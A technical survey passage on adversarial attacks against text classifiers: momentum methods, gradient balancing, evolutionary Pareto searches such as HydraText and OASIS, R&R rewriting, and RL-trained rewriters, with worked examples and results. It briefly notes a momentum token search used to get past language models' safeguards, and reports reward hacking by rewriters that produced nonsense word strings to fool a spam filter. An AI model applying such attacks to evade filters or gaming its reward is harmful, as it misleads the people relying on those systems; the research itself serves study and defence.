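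None of these experiments balances separate gradients for attack success, meaning and grammar in text. A fair test would compare each method with fixed weights tuned on other texts, keeping the starting point, the word conversion and the number of steps the same. It should also record the lengths of the gradients and the cosines between them, to show whether the goals conflict or one dominates. Li and colleagues report neither lengths nor cosines for DGSlow, although the program has to compute both gradients at every iteration.

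## What momentum does and does not resolve

MGDA, PCGrad and similar methods compute each step from the current gradients alone. In a text attack those gradients can change a lot between steps, partly because GBDA and TextGrad estimate them from random draws. Momentum replaces the current gradient with a running accumulation of past ones. If $g_t$ is the improvement direction at step $t$, the attacker moves along

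$$v_t = \mu\,v_{t-1} + g_t,$$

where $\mu$, usually between 0 and 1, sets how slowly old gradients fade. At $\mu = 0.9$, a gradient from seven steps ago still has about half its original weight.

The main benefit of momentum is a steadier direction. Suppose every gradient is a fixed signal plus independent noise. At $\mu = 0.9$, the signal in $v$ grows to ten times its size in a single gradient, while the typical size of the noise grows to only 2.3 times. The ratio of signal to noise therefore improves by a factor of 4.4, the same as averaging 19 fresh gradients at every step.

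TextGrad uses no momentum, but it averages 20 draws per step to reduce the variance of the gradient. Momentum could provide similar smoothing from one draw per step, as long as the true gradient changes slowly. TextGrad may be too fast to need it, since five steps were enough to beat the best query-based attack on every dataset tested.

### The momentum iterative attack

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, applied the idea to images. Their attack, MI-FGSM, raises the victim's loss $J$ by repeating two updates:

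$$g_{t+1} = \mu\,g_t + \frac{\nabla J(x_t)}{\lVert \nabla J(x_t) \rVert_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(g_{t+1}).$$

Dong and colleagues divide each gradient by its L1 norm, the sum of its components' absolute values. They do this because the size of the gradient varied between iterations, so a few large gradients could otherwise outweigh the rest. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes the result as accumulating gradient directions instead of raw values, which prevents strong oscillation.

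Dong and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 images, with $\mu = 1$ and ten steps, and let each pixel change by at most 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. The table gives the success rates of images made using the weights of one classifier, Inception v3, against that classifier and three others.

| Attack | Inception v3 | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
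| One step | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% |
| Ten steps, no momentum | 100.0% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% |
| Ten steps, momentum | 100.0% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

Momentum could not raise the success rate against Inception v3 itself, which was already at its maximum, but it more than doubled the rate against the other classifiers. Dong and colleagues argue that the plain iterative attack overfits to flaws specific to one model. As they increased the number of steps, images from the plain attack transferred less and less well, while those made with momentum continued to transfer well. Momentum also made successive steps point in more similar directions.

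They also mention that steadier steps may simply produce a larger change, and this possible explanation matters more for faithfulness. With ten steps of size 1.6, a pixel that moves the same way every time changes by the full 16, while one that moves up seven times and down three changes by only 6.4. Both attacks have the same limit, but the one with momentum may use more of it. Dong and colleagues did not separate the two explanations. If larger changes account for much of the gain, a text attack with momentum might transfer better partly because it alters the original more.

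Later attacks add to the method. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum* (2021) averages gradients from points sampled near the current image as well as from past steps. In *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) generate images from a written instruction and use momentum to help them fool unfamiliar models. To preserve the meaning, they separately limit the distance between each adversarial image and the one their generator would have produced without the attack.

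### Why momentum cannot settle a conflict

If the gradient stays constant, $v$ after $t$ steps is

$$v_t = \frac{1-\mu^t}{1-\mu}\,g,$$

which tends to $g/(1-\mu)$. With $\mu = 0.9$, the step grows tenfold and its direction stays the same. If a weighted sum of losses points towards a text that has lost its meaning, momentum gets there faster. In attacks that use only the sign of each component, such as the robot stickers of Tae and Lee, even the growth in length has no effect.

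Gradients that alternate between goals fare no better. Take the earlier example, in which the attack loss falls fastest along $a = (3, 1)$ and the meaning loss along $m = (-1, 1)$, and suppose the program works on each goal in turn. Then $v$ settles into a cycle between two values:

$$\frac{a + \mu m}{1-\mu^2} = (11.1,\, 10) \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{m + \mu a}{1-\mu^2} = (8.9,\, 10).$$

Both are close to the direction of the plain sum, $(2, 2)$. The gain on meaning is −1.05 after each attack step and +1.05 after each meaning step, so the total over the pair is zero, as it is for the plain sum. MGDA's step of $(0, 1)$ would have improved both goals. Momentum averages gradients over time, and when they conflict, the average still favours the larger one.

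Dividing by the L1 norm, as Dong and colleagues do, could help here, but only if each goal's gradient is divided separately. The directions become $(0.75, 0.25)$ and $(-0.5, 0.5)$, and their sum, $(0.25, 0.75)$, improves both meaning and the attack. This is a crude form of gradient balancing and would work without momentum. If the loss already combines the goals, dividing its gradient changes only the gradient's length. Taking the sign of each component would cancel the benefit, as it does for PCGrad.

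GBDA already has momentum of this limited kind. Its optimiser, Adam, keeps a running average of past gradients and divides it by a running estimate of their typical size. But Guo and colleagues fix the weights for fluency and similarity beforehand and give Adam the gradient of the single combined loss. Multiplying only the attack term by ten would therefore change Adam's steps noticeably, even though multiplying the whole loss by ten would leave them almost unchanged.

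Momentum can also harm faithfulness once an attack succeeds. TextGrad's attack loss and its gradient drop to zero as soon as the label flips, but an accumulated gradient would fade gradually. If the attack part of $v$ had reached its limit of $10g$, it would go on to contribute $9g$, $8.1g$ and so on, for a total of $90g$. That equals nine more steps at full speed after the attack has already succeeded, and the faithfulness losses would have to counteract them. However, where the attack loss keeps switching on and off near the boundary, averaging over time would make the updates smoother. An attacker could clear the attack's share of the accumulation when the label flips, but only by storing it separately from the other goals' shares.

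### A running average for each goal

Separate averages are the basis of MoCo, a method from multi-task learning by Fernnado, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning*. For each goal $i$, MoCo keeps an average $y_i$ of that goal's noisy gradients $g_i$:

$$y_i \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,y_i + \beta\,g_i.$$

Apart from a constant factor, this is momentum with $\mu = 1 - \beta$. MoCo then computes MGDA's weights from the averages instead of the latest gradients. It adjusts the weights by a small step at each iteration, with a mild penalty that keeps the solution unique, and moves along the weighted sum of the averages.

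This corrects a bias in MGDA. The formula for the weights is not linear in the gradients, so noise that averages out in the gradients does not average out in the step. Suppose the attacker can adjust only one number. The attack truly calls for +1 and meaning for −1, so the point is Pareto-stationary and MGDA should stop. Now add noise to the attack gradient, so that the program sees +3 half the time and −1 the other half:

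- When it sees +3, weights of 1/4 and 3/4 cancel the two gradients, and the step is 0.
- When it sees −1, the goals appear to agree, and the step is −1.

The average step is −0.5, so the program drifts towards meaning and away from the attack, even though the noise averages zero. With a sum that uses equal fixed weights, the steps would be +1 and −1, and the program would not drift on average.

MoCo averages each gradient over time before combining them, so the two gradients stay close to +1 and −1 and the step stays close to zero. Ordinary momentum applied to MGDA's output would instead average the steps 0 and −1 and preserve the bias. An earlier remedy averaged more samples per step as the run went on, which takes increasing amounts of computation.

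The bias would probably work against the attack goal in text. TextGrad's fluency loss can be calculated exactly from its table of probabilities, but its attack loss must be estimated from random draws. Independent noise makes a gradient longer on average, and MGDA gives longer gradients less weight. The attack would lose influence because its gradient is harder to estimate, whatever the gradient's true size.

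Fernando and colleagues demonstrated the problem on the two-variable test that Liu and colleagues used for CAGrad. Once they added noise to the gradients, MGDA, PCGrad and CAGrad no longer reached the Pareto-optimal set from every starting point, but MoCo did.

On real tasks the advantage was smaller. In two tests, one on images of streets and one on images of rooms, a single shared network did worse on average than separate networks for each task. The average shortfall on streets was 9.9% for MoCo, 11.6% for CAGrad and 18.3% for PCGrad. On rooms, it was 0.16%, 0.20% and 3.97%. The methods differ in their balancing rule as well as in averaging, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of averaging.

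The cleanest comparison adds the running averages to CAGrad on ten simulated robot tasks and changes nothing else. The success rate rose from 0.83 to 0.86, with standard errors of 0.045 and 0.022, so chance could easily explain the difference. MoCo with its own MGDA-style weights reached only 0.75.

Fernando and colleagues also proved that MoCo converges to a Pareto-stationary point without needing ever-larger samples. Under their weakest assumptions, the bound shrinks as $K^{-1/12}$ in the number of steps $K$, so halving it takes 4,096 times as many steps. If the losses are bounded, the rate improves to $K^{-2/5}$, and halving the bound takes about six times as many. Neither rate is very informative about an attack that runs for 100 steps. Fernando and colleagues acknowledge that the user cannot control which Pareto-stationary point MoCo reaches.

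### Momentum in a search over words

Programs that choose actual words can also accumulate gradients. A gradient-based search for a universal trigger normally scores candidate words using the current gradient. With momentum, it instead uses $v$, which accumulates gradients over earlier iterations or over batches of texts. Changing the length of $v$ multiplies every score by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged, so any benefit must come from the averaging.

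Suppose one word has estimated benefits of −4, −3 and 4 on three successive batches, and another has a benefit of 2 on each. The last batch alone favours the first word. With $\mu = 0.6$, the accumulated scores are

$$0.36(-4) + 0.6(-3) + 4 = 0.76 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.36(2) + 0.6(2) + 2 = 3.92,$$

so the second word wins. This suits a trigger, which has to work on many texts.

A trigger can score well on batch after batch without preserving a claim's meaning. For example, "nobody" can make a true claim false, but it may still score well consistently, and momentum would then move it further up the list. Adding a similarity loss can counter this, but momentum then accumulates both losses in the proportion the attacker has set.

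Old gradients also go out of date faster in text than in images. Each gradient estimates the effect of small changes to the text it was computed on, and replacing a word is a large change. A gradient computed before "not" was added to a sentence may be a poor guide afterwards. This would favour a smaller $\mu$ than the value of about 1 that worked best for Dong and colleagues. *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum* (2024) found that momentum raised the average success of a token search used to get past language models' safeguards, and that a moderate $\mu$ worked best.

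### Separating the two effects

None of the text attacks described so far combines momentum with gradient balancing. GBDA uses momentum with fixed weights. DGSlow, the attack on chatbots, uses MGDA's weights but no momentum, and the ablations by Li and colleagues vary only the balancing, the scoring and the selection of candidates. The effect of momentum, alone or combined with balancing, on the trade-off between attack success and faithfulness therefore remains unmeasured.

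Momentum would be a poor fit for DGSlow. DGSlow changes at most five words, one per iteration, so there is little history to accumulate. It also computes its gradients on an actual text instead of sampling words, so they have less of the noise that MoCo is meant to correct.

An experiment on images comes closest to a separate measurement. Dong and colleagues attacked three classifiers at once, weighting them equally, and tested the resulting images on a fourth. They varied whether the attack used momentum and whether it averaged the classifiers' losses or their logits (the raw scores from which a classifier computes its probabilities). The table gives the success rate against the fourth classifier.

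| Classifier held out | Losses, no momentum | Logits, no momentum | Losses, momentum | Logits, momentum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inception v3 | 63.1% | 72.1% | 81.9% | 87.9% |
| Inception v4 | 50.2% | 61.0% | 72.5% | 81.2% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 45.9% | 54.4% | 70.8% | 76.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 40.1% | 43.5% | 65.2% | 69.6% |

Momentum added 16 to 26 percentage points whether losses or logits were merged. Merging logits instead of losses added 3 to 11 points without momentum and 4 to 9 with it, so the choice of how to combine the goals still mattered with momentum. However, the goals in this experiment were all of one kind, with no opposing loss for faithfulness.

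## Searching for trade-offs without gradients

An attacker who sees only the victim model's outputs can use an evolutionary algorithm instead of gradient balancing and momentum, which require gradients. The algorithm keeps a population of candidate texts, recombines and mutates them, scores the results and discards the worst.

In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) describe GAversary, a recent example with a single objective. It stores each candidate as a list of replacements. For "green grapes are very tasty", the list might put "apples" in position 2 and "highly" in position 4. Of the 60 candidates, those closest to being misclassified are most likely to become parents. A child inherits each of its parents' replacements with probability one half, and mutation then adds or revises one. The search stops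 when a candidate fools the victim model, or after 20 generations.

In the best case, GAversary cut a classifier's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, while BAE left it at 27.6%. But GAversary changed nearly twice as many words as BAE. It selects candidates only by the classifier's scores, so a text with ten changes can rank above one with two. Multi-objective algorithms select candidates by Pareto dominance instead.

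### One generation

Suppose the original review is "a gentle film with a clever ending", which the victim model correctly labels positive. The population has four texts, A to D. The attack score is the probability the victim assigns to "negative".

| | Text | Attack | Similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | a gentle film with a clever ending (the original) | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| B | a mild film with a clever ending | 0.30 | 0.95 |
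| C | a gentle film with a crafty ending | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| D | a mild movie with a clever finish | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| E | a mild film with a crafty ending (new) | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| F | a gentle film with a clever finale (new) | 0.15 | 0.97 |

The program recombines B and C by cutting both after the fourth word and swapping the second halves. One child, E, has both changes. The other is a copy of the original until mutation replaces "ending" with "finale" and produces F.

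There are now six texts, and only four can be kept. B beats C on both scores, and E beats D on both, so C and D drop out. None of the remaining four dominates another, so they form the next population. Selecting on the attack score alone would have kept E, D, B and C, and lost the two texts closest to the original.

There are often more undominated texts than places. NSGA-II, a widely used algorithm from 2002, then gives priority to texts in sparsely populated parts of the front. It always keeps the extremes, here A and E. For every other text, it takes the gap between the text's two neighbours on each score, divides it by the full range of that score, and adds up the results. The total is 0.80 for F and 1.61 for B, so with only three places the algorithm would drop F.

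### Mathai and colleagues' six stages

NSGA-II selects the texts in an attack that Mathai, Khare and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks On Text Classifiers Using Multi-Objective Genetic Optimization*. It has six stages:

1. **Initialisation.** A sentence encoder called InferSent identifies important words, and the program looks up near-synonyms in two sets of word vectors. It builds texts from combinations of replacements and keeps a random sample of 64.
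2. **Mutation.** A small network trained to reproduce its input rewrites each text. Its best guess is usually the same sentence, but its next four guesses tend to differ by a word or two. In the stronger version of the attack, half the population gets typing errors instead.
3. **Fitness evaluation.** The program scores every text on three objectives.
4. **Mating pool.** Texts compete, and the dominant one becomes a parent. If neither dominates, the one in the less crowded part of the front wins.
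5. **Crossover.** Parents swap everything after a random word. The program keeps a mutated and an unmutated form of each text and crosses them separately, so two parents have four children.
6. **Dominance evaluation.** NSGA-II selects the next population from the parents and children together.

The last five stages repeat up to 60 times, or until the population stops changing.

The first objective is the change in the victim's predicted probability. The second is the overlap between the two texts, compared word by word at each position. If $k$ of $n$ words differ, the overlap is $(n-k)/(n+k)$, so two changes in a seven-word review give 5/9, or 0.56. The third is InferSent's similarity score. Grammar is not an objective, and the program uses perplexity only to pick its final text.

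The first objective is flawed because Mathai and colleagues define it as the absolute change in the probability the victim gives the correct label. Raising that probability from 0.6 to 0.9 therefore scores as well as lowering it to 0.3. This matters little when the probability starts near 1, since it then has little room to rise.

Mathai and colleagues attacked three LSTM classifiers. On short film reviews, the version of their attack with typing errors succeeded 65.7% of the time on average, compared with 43.9% for DeepWordBug, an attack that misspells words. It changed about two words per review, while DeepWordBug changed nearly six. On longer reviews, the success rates were 36.5% for their attack and 18.1% for DeepWordBug. Without typing errors, their attack's average success rate on short reviews fell to 50.3%. In a study with 34 computer scientists, people gave the original and altered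 texts the same label 94% of the time and judged their meanings to be the same 85% of the time.

Liu and colleagues, who developed HydraText, judged this attack significantly inferior to existing single-objective ones, based on its published results and without running it themselves. The gap does look large. Using word replacements alone, the 2020 attack fooled a word-based LSTM on 23.6% of long film reviews, while TextFooler fooled Liu and colleagues' own word-based LSTM on 99.7% of reviews. The comparison is loose, because the classifiers differed and Liu and colleagues left out reviews of more than 100 words.

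Part of the weakness may come from the first stage, which uses InferSent to pick words that matter to the sentence's meaning. These are not necessarily the words that affect the victim model's prediction, so replacing them could reduce similarity without helping the attack much. Mathai and colleagues suggest choosing words with LIME, a method for estimating which words a classifier relies on.

Their overlap score also counts a one-letter typo as a whole changed word. MOATG, a program by Wang, Li and Li (2025), has separate objectives and dominance rules for changes to characters, words and sentences. On average, it reportedly raises attack success by 5.38% and cuts word error rate by 1.48%. These gains are modest even if the figures are percentage points, the more generous reading.

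### HydraText

HydraText starts with a population containing only the original text. In each generation, it picks a random member and makes three children from it without crossover: one with an additional word replaced, one with a replaced word restored, and one with a replacement swapped for another. A child joins the population unless an existing text dominates it, and it removes any texts that it dominates or equals.

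Of the three objectives, only the attack score and the number of changed words determine dominance, and similarity is used to break ties. Liu and colleagues chose this partly because texts with fewer changes tend to be more similar to the original anyway. It also keeps the population small, since at most one text can survive for each number of changes. But when two texts both fool the victim model, one drastic replacement always beats two mild ones, even if the first text has a similarity of 0.60 and the second 0.95.

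When the victim model returns scores, the attack score is one minus the probability of the correct label, or 1 once the label flips. When it returns only labels, the program can't measure how close a failed text came to flipping the label. Liu and colleagues noticed that texts with more changes tend to be closer to success, so they use the number of changed words as the attack score until the label flips, when the score becomes infinite. One objective then favours more changes while the other favours fewer, so no failed text can dominate another with a different number of changes. The search tries random replacements until one succeeds. The successful text then eliminates every text with at least as many changes, and the search looks for a success with fewer.

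Liu and colleagues tested HydraText on two film-review datasets, one news dataset and two natural language inference datasets, with three victim models for each. They attacked 44,237 inputs that the models had classified correctly, and counted an attack as a failure if it changed more than 25% of the words. The table shows the results for BERT on news stories. PWWS, like TextFooler, replaces words in order of importance. PSO moves a population of texts towards the best ones found so far, and GADe is a genetic attack that starts from a text that already fools the victim.

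| Attack | Victim returns | Success | Words changed | Similarity | Queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PWWS | scores | 47.0% | 15.3% | 0.49 | 72 |
| TextFooler | scores | 57.5% | 12.9% | 0.65 | 338 |
| GeneticAttack | scores | 34.8% | 12.8% | 0.59 | 4,326 |
| PSO | scores | 66.4% | 13.6% | 0.61 | 5,126 |
| HydraText | scores | 75.0% | 11.7% | 0.68 | 1,357 |
| GADe | labels | 91.3% | 11.9% | 0.69 | 3,425 |
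| HydraText | labels | 96.3% | 8.7% | 0.73 | 3,804 |

HydraText's best results were on News. With access to scores, it had the highest success rate, or tied for it, in nine of the 15 combinations of dataset and model. It had the highest similarity in all 15 and changed the fewest words in 14. It also had the lowest perplexity in 12, although it does not optimise perplexity. With labels only, it had a higher success rate than GADe in every case.

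HydraText did better on news with labels than with scores, even though scores give it more information, probably because it used different lists of replacement words. With scores, it took words from a dictionary that groups them by basic units of meaning, as PSO does. With labels, it used synonyms, as GADe does. PSO and GADe are therefore the fairest comparisons, since HydraText's lead over TextFooler may come partly from its vocabulary.

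In the short review "a terrific date movie, whatever your orientation", HydraText changed "terrific" to "glamorous", PSO changed it to "heavy", and GADe produced "a sumptuous yesterday movie". Five film fans judged a sample of such texts. They gave the original label to 77.8% of HydraText's texts, 66.7% of PSO's and 63.0% of GADe's, so even with HydraText, more than a fifth of the apparent successes changed the label that people would give. They also rated the texts from 1 (machine-generated) to 5 (human-written), and the averages were 3.59 for HydraText, 3.18 for PSO and 2.96 for GADe.

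Liu and colleagues report a sample of 400 texts. This is probably the approximate total across all attacks, because the percentages don't correspond to whole numbers out of 400 for each attack. With about 135 texts per attack, HydraText's 11-point lead over PSO would be only about two standard errors.

### Why an extra objective can help the attack

An attacker who doesn't care about faithfulness might still benefit from including it as an objective. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that extra objectives can keep a population more varied and reduce the number of local optima.

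For example, suppose the text with the highest attack score has three changes and a score of 0.48, and no single edit improves it. A program that kept only this text would be stuck. HydraText may still have texts with zero, one or two changes, because a text with more changes cannot dominate them. An edit to one of those might flip the label.

HydraText's results fit this explanation but don't establish it. With the same vocabulary, its success rate was higher than PSO's in ten of the 15 combinations, lower in four and equal in one. The gains were large only on news. Liu and colleagues attribute the attack's strength to its three kinds of edit, since most of the other attacks use only one. The 25% limit also helps an attack that minimises changes, because some of the other attacks' texts would fool the victim but count as failures for exceeding the limit.

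*OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, 2026) is a more direct test. It evolves sequences of attacks instead of texts. Each sequence runs three different label-only attacks from a pool of seven, moving to the next if one fails, which gives 210 possible sequences. OASIS uses NSGA-II on 100 film reviews to search for sequences with a high success rate and few changed words, then applies a single chosen sequence to other datasets and victim models.

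On the Yahoo dataset, the chosen sequence succeeded 56.5% of the time. When Chen and colleagues removed the objective of changing few words, leaving the search to optimise success alone, the success rate fell to 27.3%. A plausible explanation is that the highest-scoring sequences overfitted the 100 film reviews. If so, the second objective helped by reducing overfitting, which is a different benefit from escaping dead ends within a single text.

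### R&R: one score, with some steps backwards

R&R ("rewrite and rollback"), by Xu and colleagues, doesn't keep a front. It combines the goals into a single "critique score":

$$C(x') = 5\min\!\left(1 - \frac{\text{PPL}(x')}{\text{PPL}(x)},\,0\right) + 20\min(s - 0.95,\,0) + 2\min(g,\,0).$$

Here $s$ is the similarity score, and $g$ is the log-probability of the best wrong label minus that of the correct one. Each term is zero once its goal is met, so the best possible total is zero. A drop in similarity from 0.95 to 0.90 worsens the total by one point, as does a 20% rise in perplexity over the original text's.

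These cut-offs make R&R more flexible than a plain weighted sum. In the earlier example of three texts, no weighted sum could select the compromise, B. With a cut-off, A gets no extra credit for causing a more confident error, so B beats A on faithfulness. B also beats C if the attack term has enough weight.

In each rewriting step, R&R hides three consecutive words and fills the gap with two, three or four new ones. BERT proposes words that fit the context, and word vectors favour those that restore the lost meaning. If the critique score rises, R&R accepts the rewrite. If it falls, R&R accepts the rewrite with probability

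$$\exp\bigl(C(\text{new}) - C(\text{old})\bigr).$$

A rewrite that lowers the score by one point has a 37% chance of being accepted, and one that lowers it by three points has a 5% chance. When Xu and colleagues accepted only improvements, the success rate fell.

After every ten rewriting steps, R&R tries to undo unnecessary changes in the texts that already fool the victim. It works from right to left and reverses each edit unless doing so would restore the correct label. This can introduce grammatical errors, but later rewrites can repair them. In tests of this rollback, omitting it gave the worst results, and doing it once at the end was worse than doing it regularly.

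The table gives the success rates against BERT, counting only texts with a similarity above 0.95. The CLARE attack uses a language model to rewrite one word at a time.

| Dataset | TextFooler | CLARE | R&R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News topics | 16.8% | 28.8% | 54.1% |
| Film reviews | 26.0% | 48.4% | 63.4% |
| Question types | 1.8% | 2.5% | 10.8% |
| Hate speech | 30.6% | 31.0% | 55.3% |
| Fake news | 29.9% | 48.9% | 57.0% |

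R&R also had the highest success rate on all five datasets against RoBERTa-large, a larger relative of BERT, and FastText, a simple, fast classifier. Its average lead over CLARE was 16.2 percentage points for BERT, 12.8 for RoBERTa and 14.0 for FastText. The 0.95 threshold suits R&R, which targets that value, but R&R also led at most of the other thresholds that Xu and colleagues tried.

Some of R&R's edits are tiny. Changing "the impressive cast list" to "this impressive cast list" made a classifier label a review positive, though the review went on to call the film "pure junk". Other edits are less clear-cut. In a story about DNA evidence, changing "private lab" to "bio testing company" switched the label from technology to business.

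Xu and colleagues did not compare R&R with a multi-objective search, so their results don't show whether optimizing a single score works better than searching for a Pareto front. Unlike TextFooler and CLARE, R&R also rewrites several words at once, which may account for some of its lead over them.

### Choosing one text from the front

A front contains several texts, but the attacker usually needs only one. In the worked generation, the front consisted of A, F, B and E, and only E fooled the victim.

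Mathai and colleagues rank the final population by

$$\frac{\text{word overlap} \times \text{similarity}}{(\text{perplexity loss})^{1.2}}.$$

The formula leaves out the attack score, so if the four texts were equally fluent, it would select A, the unaltered original. It makes sense only for texts that already fool the victim, which is presumably how Mathai and colleagues used it. The exponent of 1.2 is also a chosen weight, so the final selection reintroduces a preference between goals.

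OASIS uses a rule called TOPSIS. It builds an ideal point from the best value of each score and an anti-ideal point from the worst, then selects the option with the highest value of

$$\frac{d^-}{d^+ + d^-},$$

where $d^+$ is the distance to the ideal and $d^-$ the distance to the anti-ideal. Scaling both scores in the worked generation to run from 0 to 1 gives 0.50 for A, 0.49 for F, 0.54 for B and 0.50 for E. TOPSIS therefore selects B, a good compromise that doesn't fool the victim. The rule suits OASIS better because its attack score is a success rate over many texts, so a compromise still produces successes. Without TOPSIS, OASIS's success rate on Yahoo fell from 56.5% to 38.8%.

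HydraText doesn't need a separate rule for choosing among successful texts. They all have the same attack score, so the one with the fewest changes eliminates the others, and similarity breaks any tie. Liu and colleagues prove that the final population can contain at most one successful text. In the example, HydraText would return E. The order of the objectives still reflects the attacker's preferences, so someone who cared more about similarity than about making few changes would have to alter that order.

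### The cost in queries

Scoring a population takes many queries. HydraText reduces the number by storing earlier answers and by stopping once it has tried every one-word change to its best text. With access to scores, it used about four times as many queries as TextFooler on the news stories, but only about a quarter as many as PSO. All three needed fewer queries on short film reviews, where HydraText used 272, TextFooler 128 and PSO 502. With access only to labels, HydraText needed 19.5% more queries than GADe on average.

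R&R rewrites 50 copies of a text in parallel for up to 200 steps, so it could test up to 10,000 rewrites, not counting rollbacks. It usually stops earlier, once half the copies fool the victim model. R&R took 15.8 seconds on average to attack a film review, compared with 14.4 for CLARE and 0.45 for TextFooler. The 2020 attack by Mathai and colleagues took three seconds per generation with its rewriting network, or three minutes for a full run of 60 generations.

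These budgets are much larger than those in recent work on label-only attacks. *HQA-Attack*, from 2024, called a limit of 1,000 queries tight. In 2026, Liang and colleagues allowed 100 queries in one of their tests on Yelp reviews. HLBB, a genetic attack, succeeded on 6.4% of the reviews, and their own PivotAttack on 9.7%. A search that needs hundreds of queries to start improving its texts is of little use under such a limit.

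An attacker can make fewer queries by reusing what earlier searches found. OASIS searches for a sequence of attacks once, but those attacks still query the victim model for every new text. *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact* (2025) builds a dictionary of word replacements from earlier data and uses it to attack sentiment classifiers. This attack averaged 27.5 queries per text and succeeded on 99.7% of texts.

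## Training a model to rewrite text under several rewards

Most of the attacks described so far run a new search for every text. An attacker can instead train a language model to do the rewriting. As in ordinary multi-task learning, the goals then all affect the same weights. Those weights are shared across the whole training set, so the model has to learn ways of rewriting that work for most texts.

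### One step of training

A rewriter with weights $\theta$ takes the original $x$ and writes $x'$ one token at a time, with probability $\pi_\theta(x' \mid x)$. Since it picks actual words, the victim's answer has no gradient with respect to $\theta$. Reinforcement learning gets round this by scoring finished texts, usually with a weighted mix of rewards:

$$r(x, x') = \lambda_{\text{att}}\, r_{\text{att}} + \lambda_{\text{mean}}\, r_{\text{mean}}.$$

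Here $r_{\text{att}}$ might be the drop in the victim's confidence and $r_{\text{mean}}$ the similarity score. The training step is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x' \mid x),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $b$ is a baseline, such as the average reward of recent texts. The gradient points towards weights that make $x'$ more probable. A text that beats the baseline therefore becomes more likely in future, and one that falls short becomes less likely. This method, called REINFORCE, is the simplest kind of policy gradient, and it needs only the victim's confidence scores.

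Suppose the rewriter produces two versions of a review. The first lowers the victim's confidence by 0.6 at a similarity of 0.9, and the second lowers it by 0.8 at a similarity of 0.3. If attack and similarity each have a weight of 0.5, their rewards are 0.75 and 0.55, so training favours the first. Changing the weights to 0.8 for attack and 0.2 for similarity makes the rewards 0.66 and 0.70, so training favours the second.

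An attacker could compute a separate policy gradient for each goal and balance them with MGDA or PCGrad, but this would require more than one text per step. With a single text, the gradients would all be multiples of the same vector, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x' \mid x)$, so any two could only point in the same direction or in opposite directions. The angle between them becomes informative only over a larger batch. The reinforcement-learning attacks described below all combine their rewards into one number before computing a gradient.

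### Rewriters that exploit the reward

In *DANCin SEQ2SEQ*, Wong (2017) trained a model to rewrite spam so that a spam filter would accept it as legitimate email. The reward combined the filter's probability for "legitimate" with a similarity score from a separate network trained only to reproduce emails. Wong tried weights of 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 on the filter's probability and put the rest on similarity.

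Some early edits were sensible, such as replacing "free life insurance quotes" with "online insurance quotes". They raised the filter's probability for "legitimate" but usually left it far below one half. Later in training, the rewriter began to produce strings of words common in the dataset's Enron business emails, such as "consulting hourahead calculation terminated agenda". The filter ignores word order, so it classified these strings as legitimate email.

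The reward mix made this a good strategy. With equal weights, an unaltered spam message earns about 0.5, all for similarity, while a meaningless string that completely fools the filter at a similarity of 0.3 earns 0.65. Exploiting a reward without doing what its designer intended is known as reward hacking. Wong's training was also unstable, and every rewriter collapsed into repetitive, nearly meaningless text within one to four passes through the data.

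In 2022, Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues, in *A Multi-Faceted Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, started from a model that could already paraphrase. Their reward is the all-or-nothing one described earlier. They also penalise the rewriter for drifting away from the original paraphraser, $\rho$. For a text of $T$ tokens, the penalty is

$$\frac{\beta}{T}\bigl(\log \pi_\theta(x' \mid x) - \log \rho(x' \mid x)\bigr),$$

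which is an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If the trained model finds a ten-token text 1,000 times as probable as the paraphraser does, the penalty is $0.69\beta$. Because the paraphraser mostly writes acceptable prose, this works as a soft goal for grammar alongside the hard constraints.

The baseline is the average reward over 48 rewrites of the same original. A text that breaks a constraint earns zero, so it becomes less probable if other rewrites of that original succeed. If none succeed, the baseline is also zero, and only the KL penalty gives the model a training signal. Starting from a paraphraser reduces this problem, since before adversarial training it could already fool the victim on 15% to 31% of film reviews, depending on how it generated its 48 rewrites.

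The model still found shortcuts. Roth and colleagues list many of them for a review that says a film "fails to hit the entertainment bull's-eye". The model deleted "fails to", padded the end with "and and and", added a phone number, put a few words into French and appended "but why?". It also cut the review down to the film's title. Roth and colleagues added specific rules only for length and for words such as "however", and relied on the general checks on contradiction, similarity and acceptability for the rest.

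With its best decoding method, the trained model fooled the victim on 85.5% of film reviews, compared with 14.5% for the untrained paraphraser using the same method. Under the same constraints, TextFooler succeeded on 67.7% with a similar number of queries. The strongest search reached 93.9% but needed an average of 976 queries per review, compared with 48 for the trained model, excluding queries made during training. The 85.5% success rate comes from the best of three runs, which varied widely.

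A small check on financial news suggests that the constraints let many bad texts through. People gave the original label to only 59% of the trained model's successful texts, so the other 41% were not adversarial examples. They gave the original label to 50% of the successful texts from the strongest search and to all of those from the untrained paraphraser.

A better measure of meaning might close some of these loopholes. Kassem and Saad (2024), in *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack*, point out that BERTScore rates "I bought an iPad" and "I bought a Laptop" as very similar. They instead use a natural language inference model to estimate how strongly each text implies the other, and average the two results. Their reward weights this average and the victim model's error at 0.5 each, and also includes a KL penalty.

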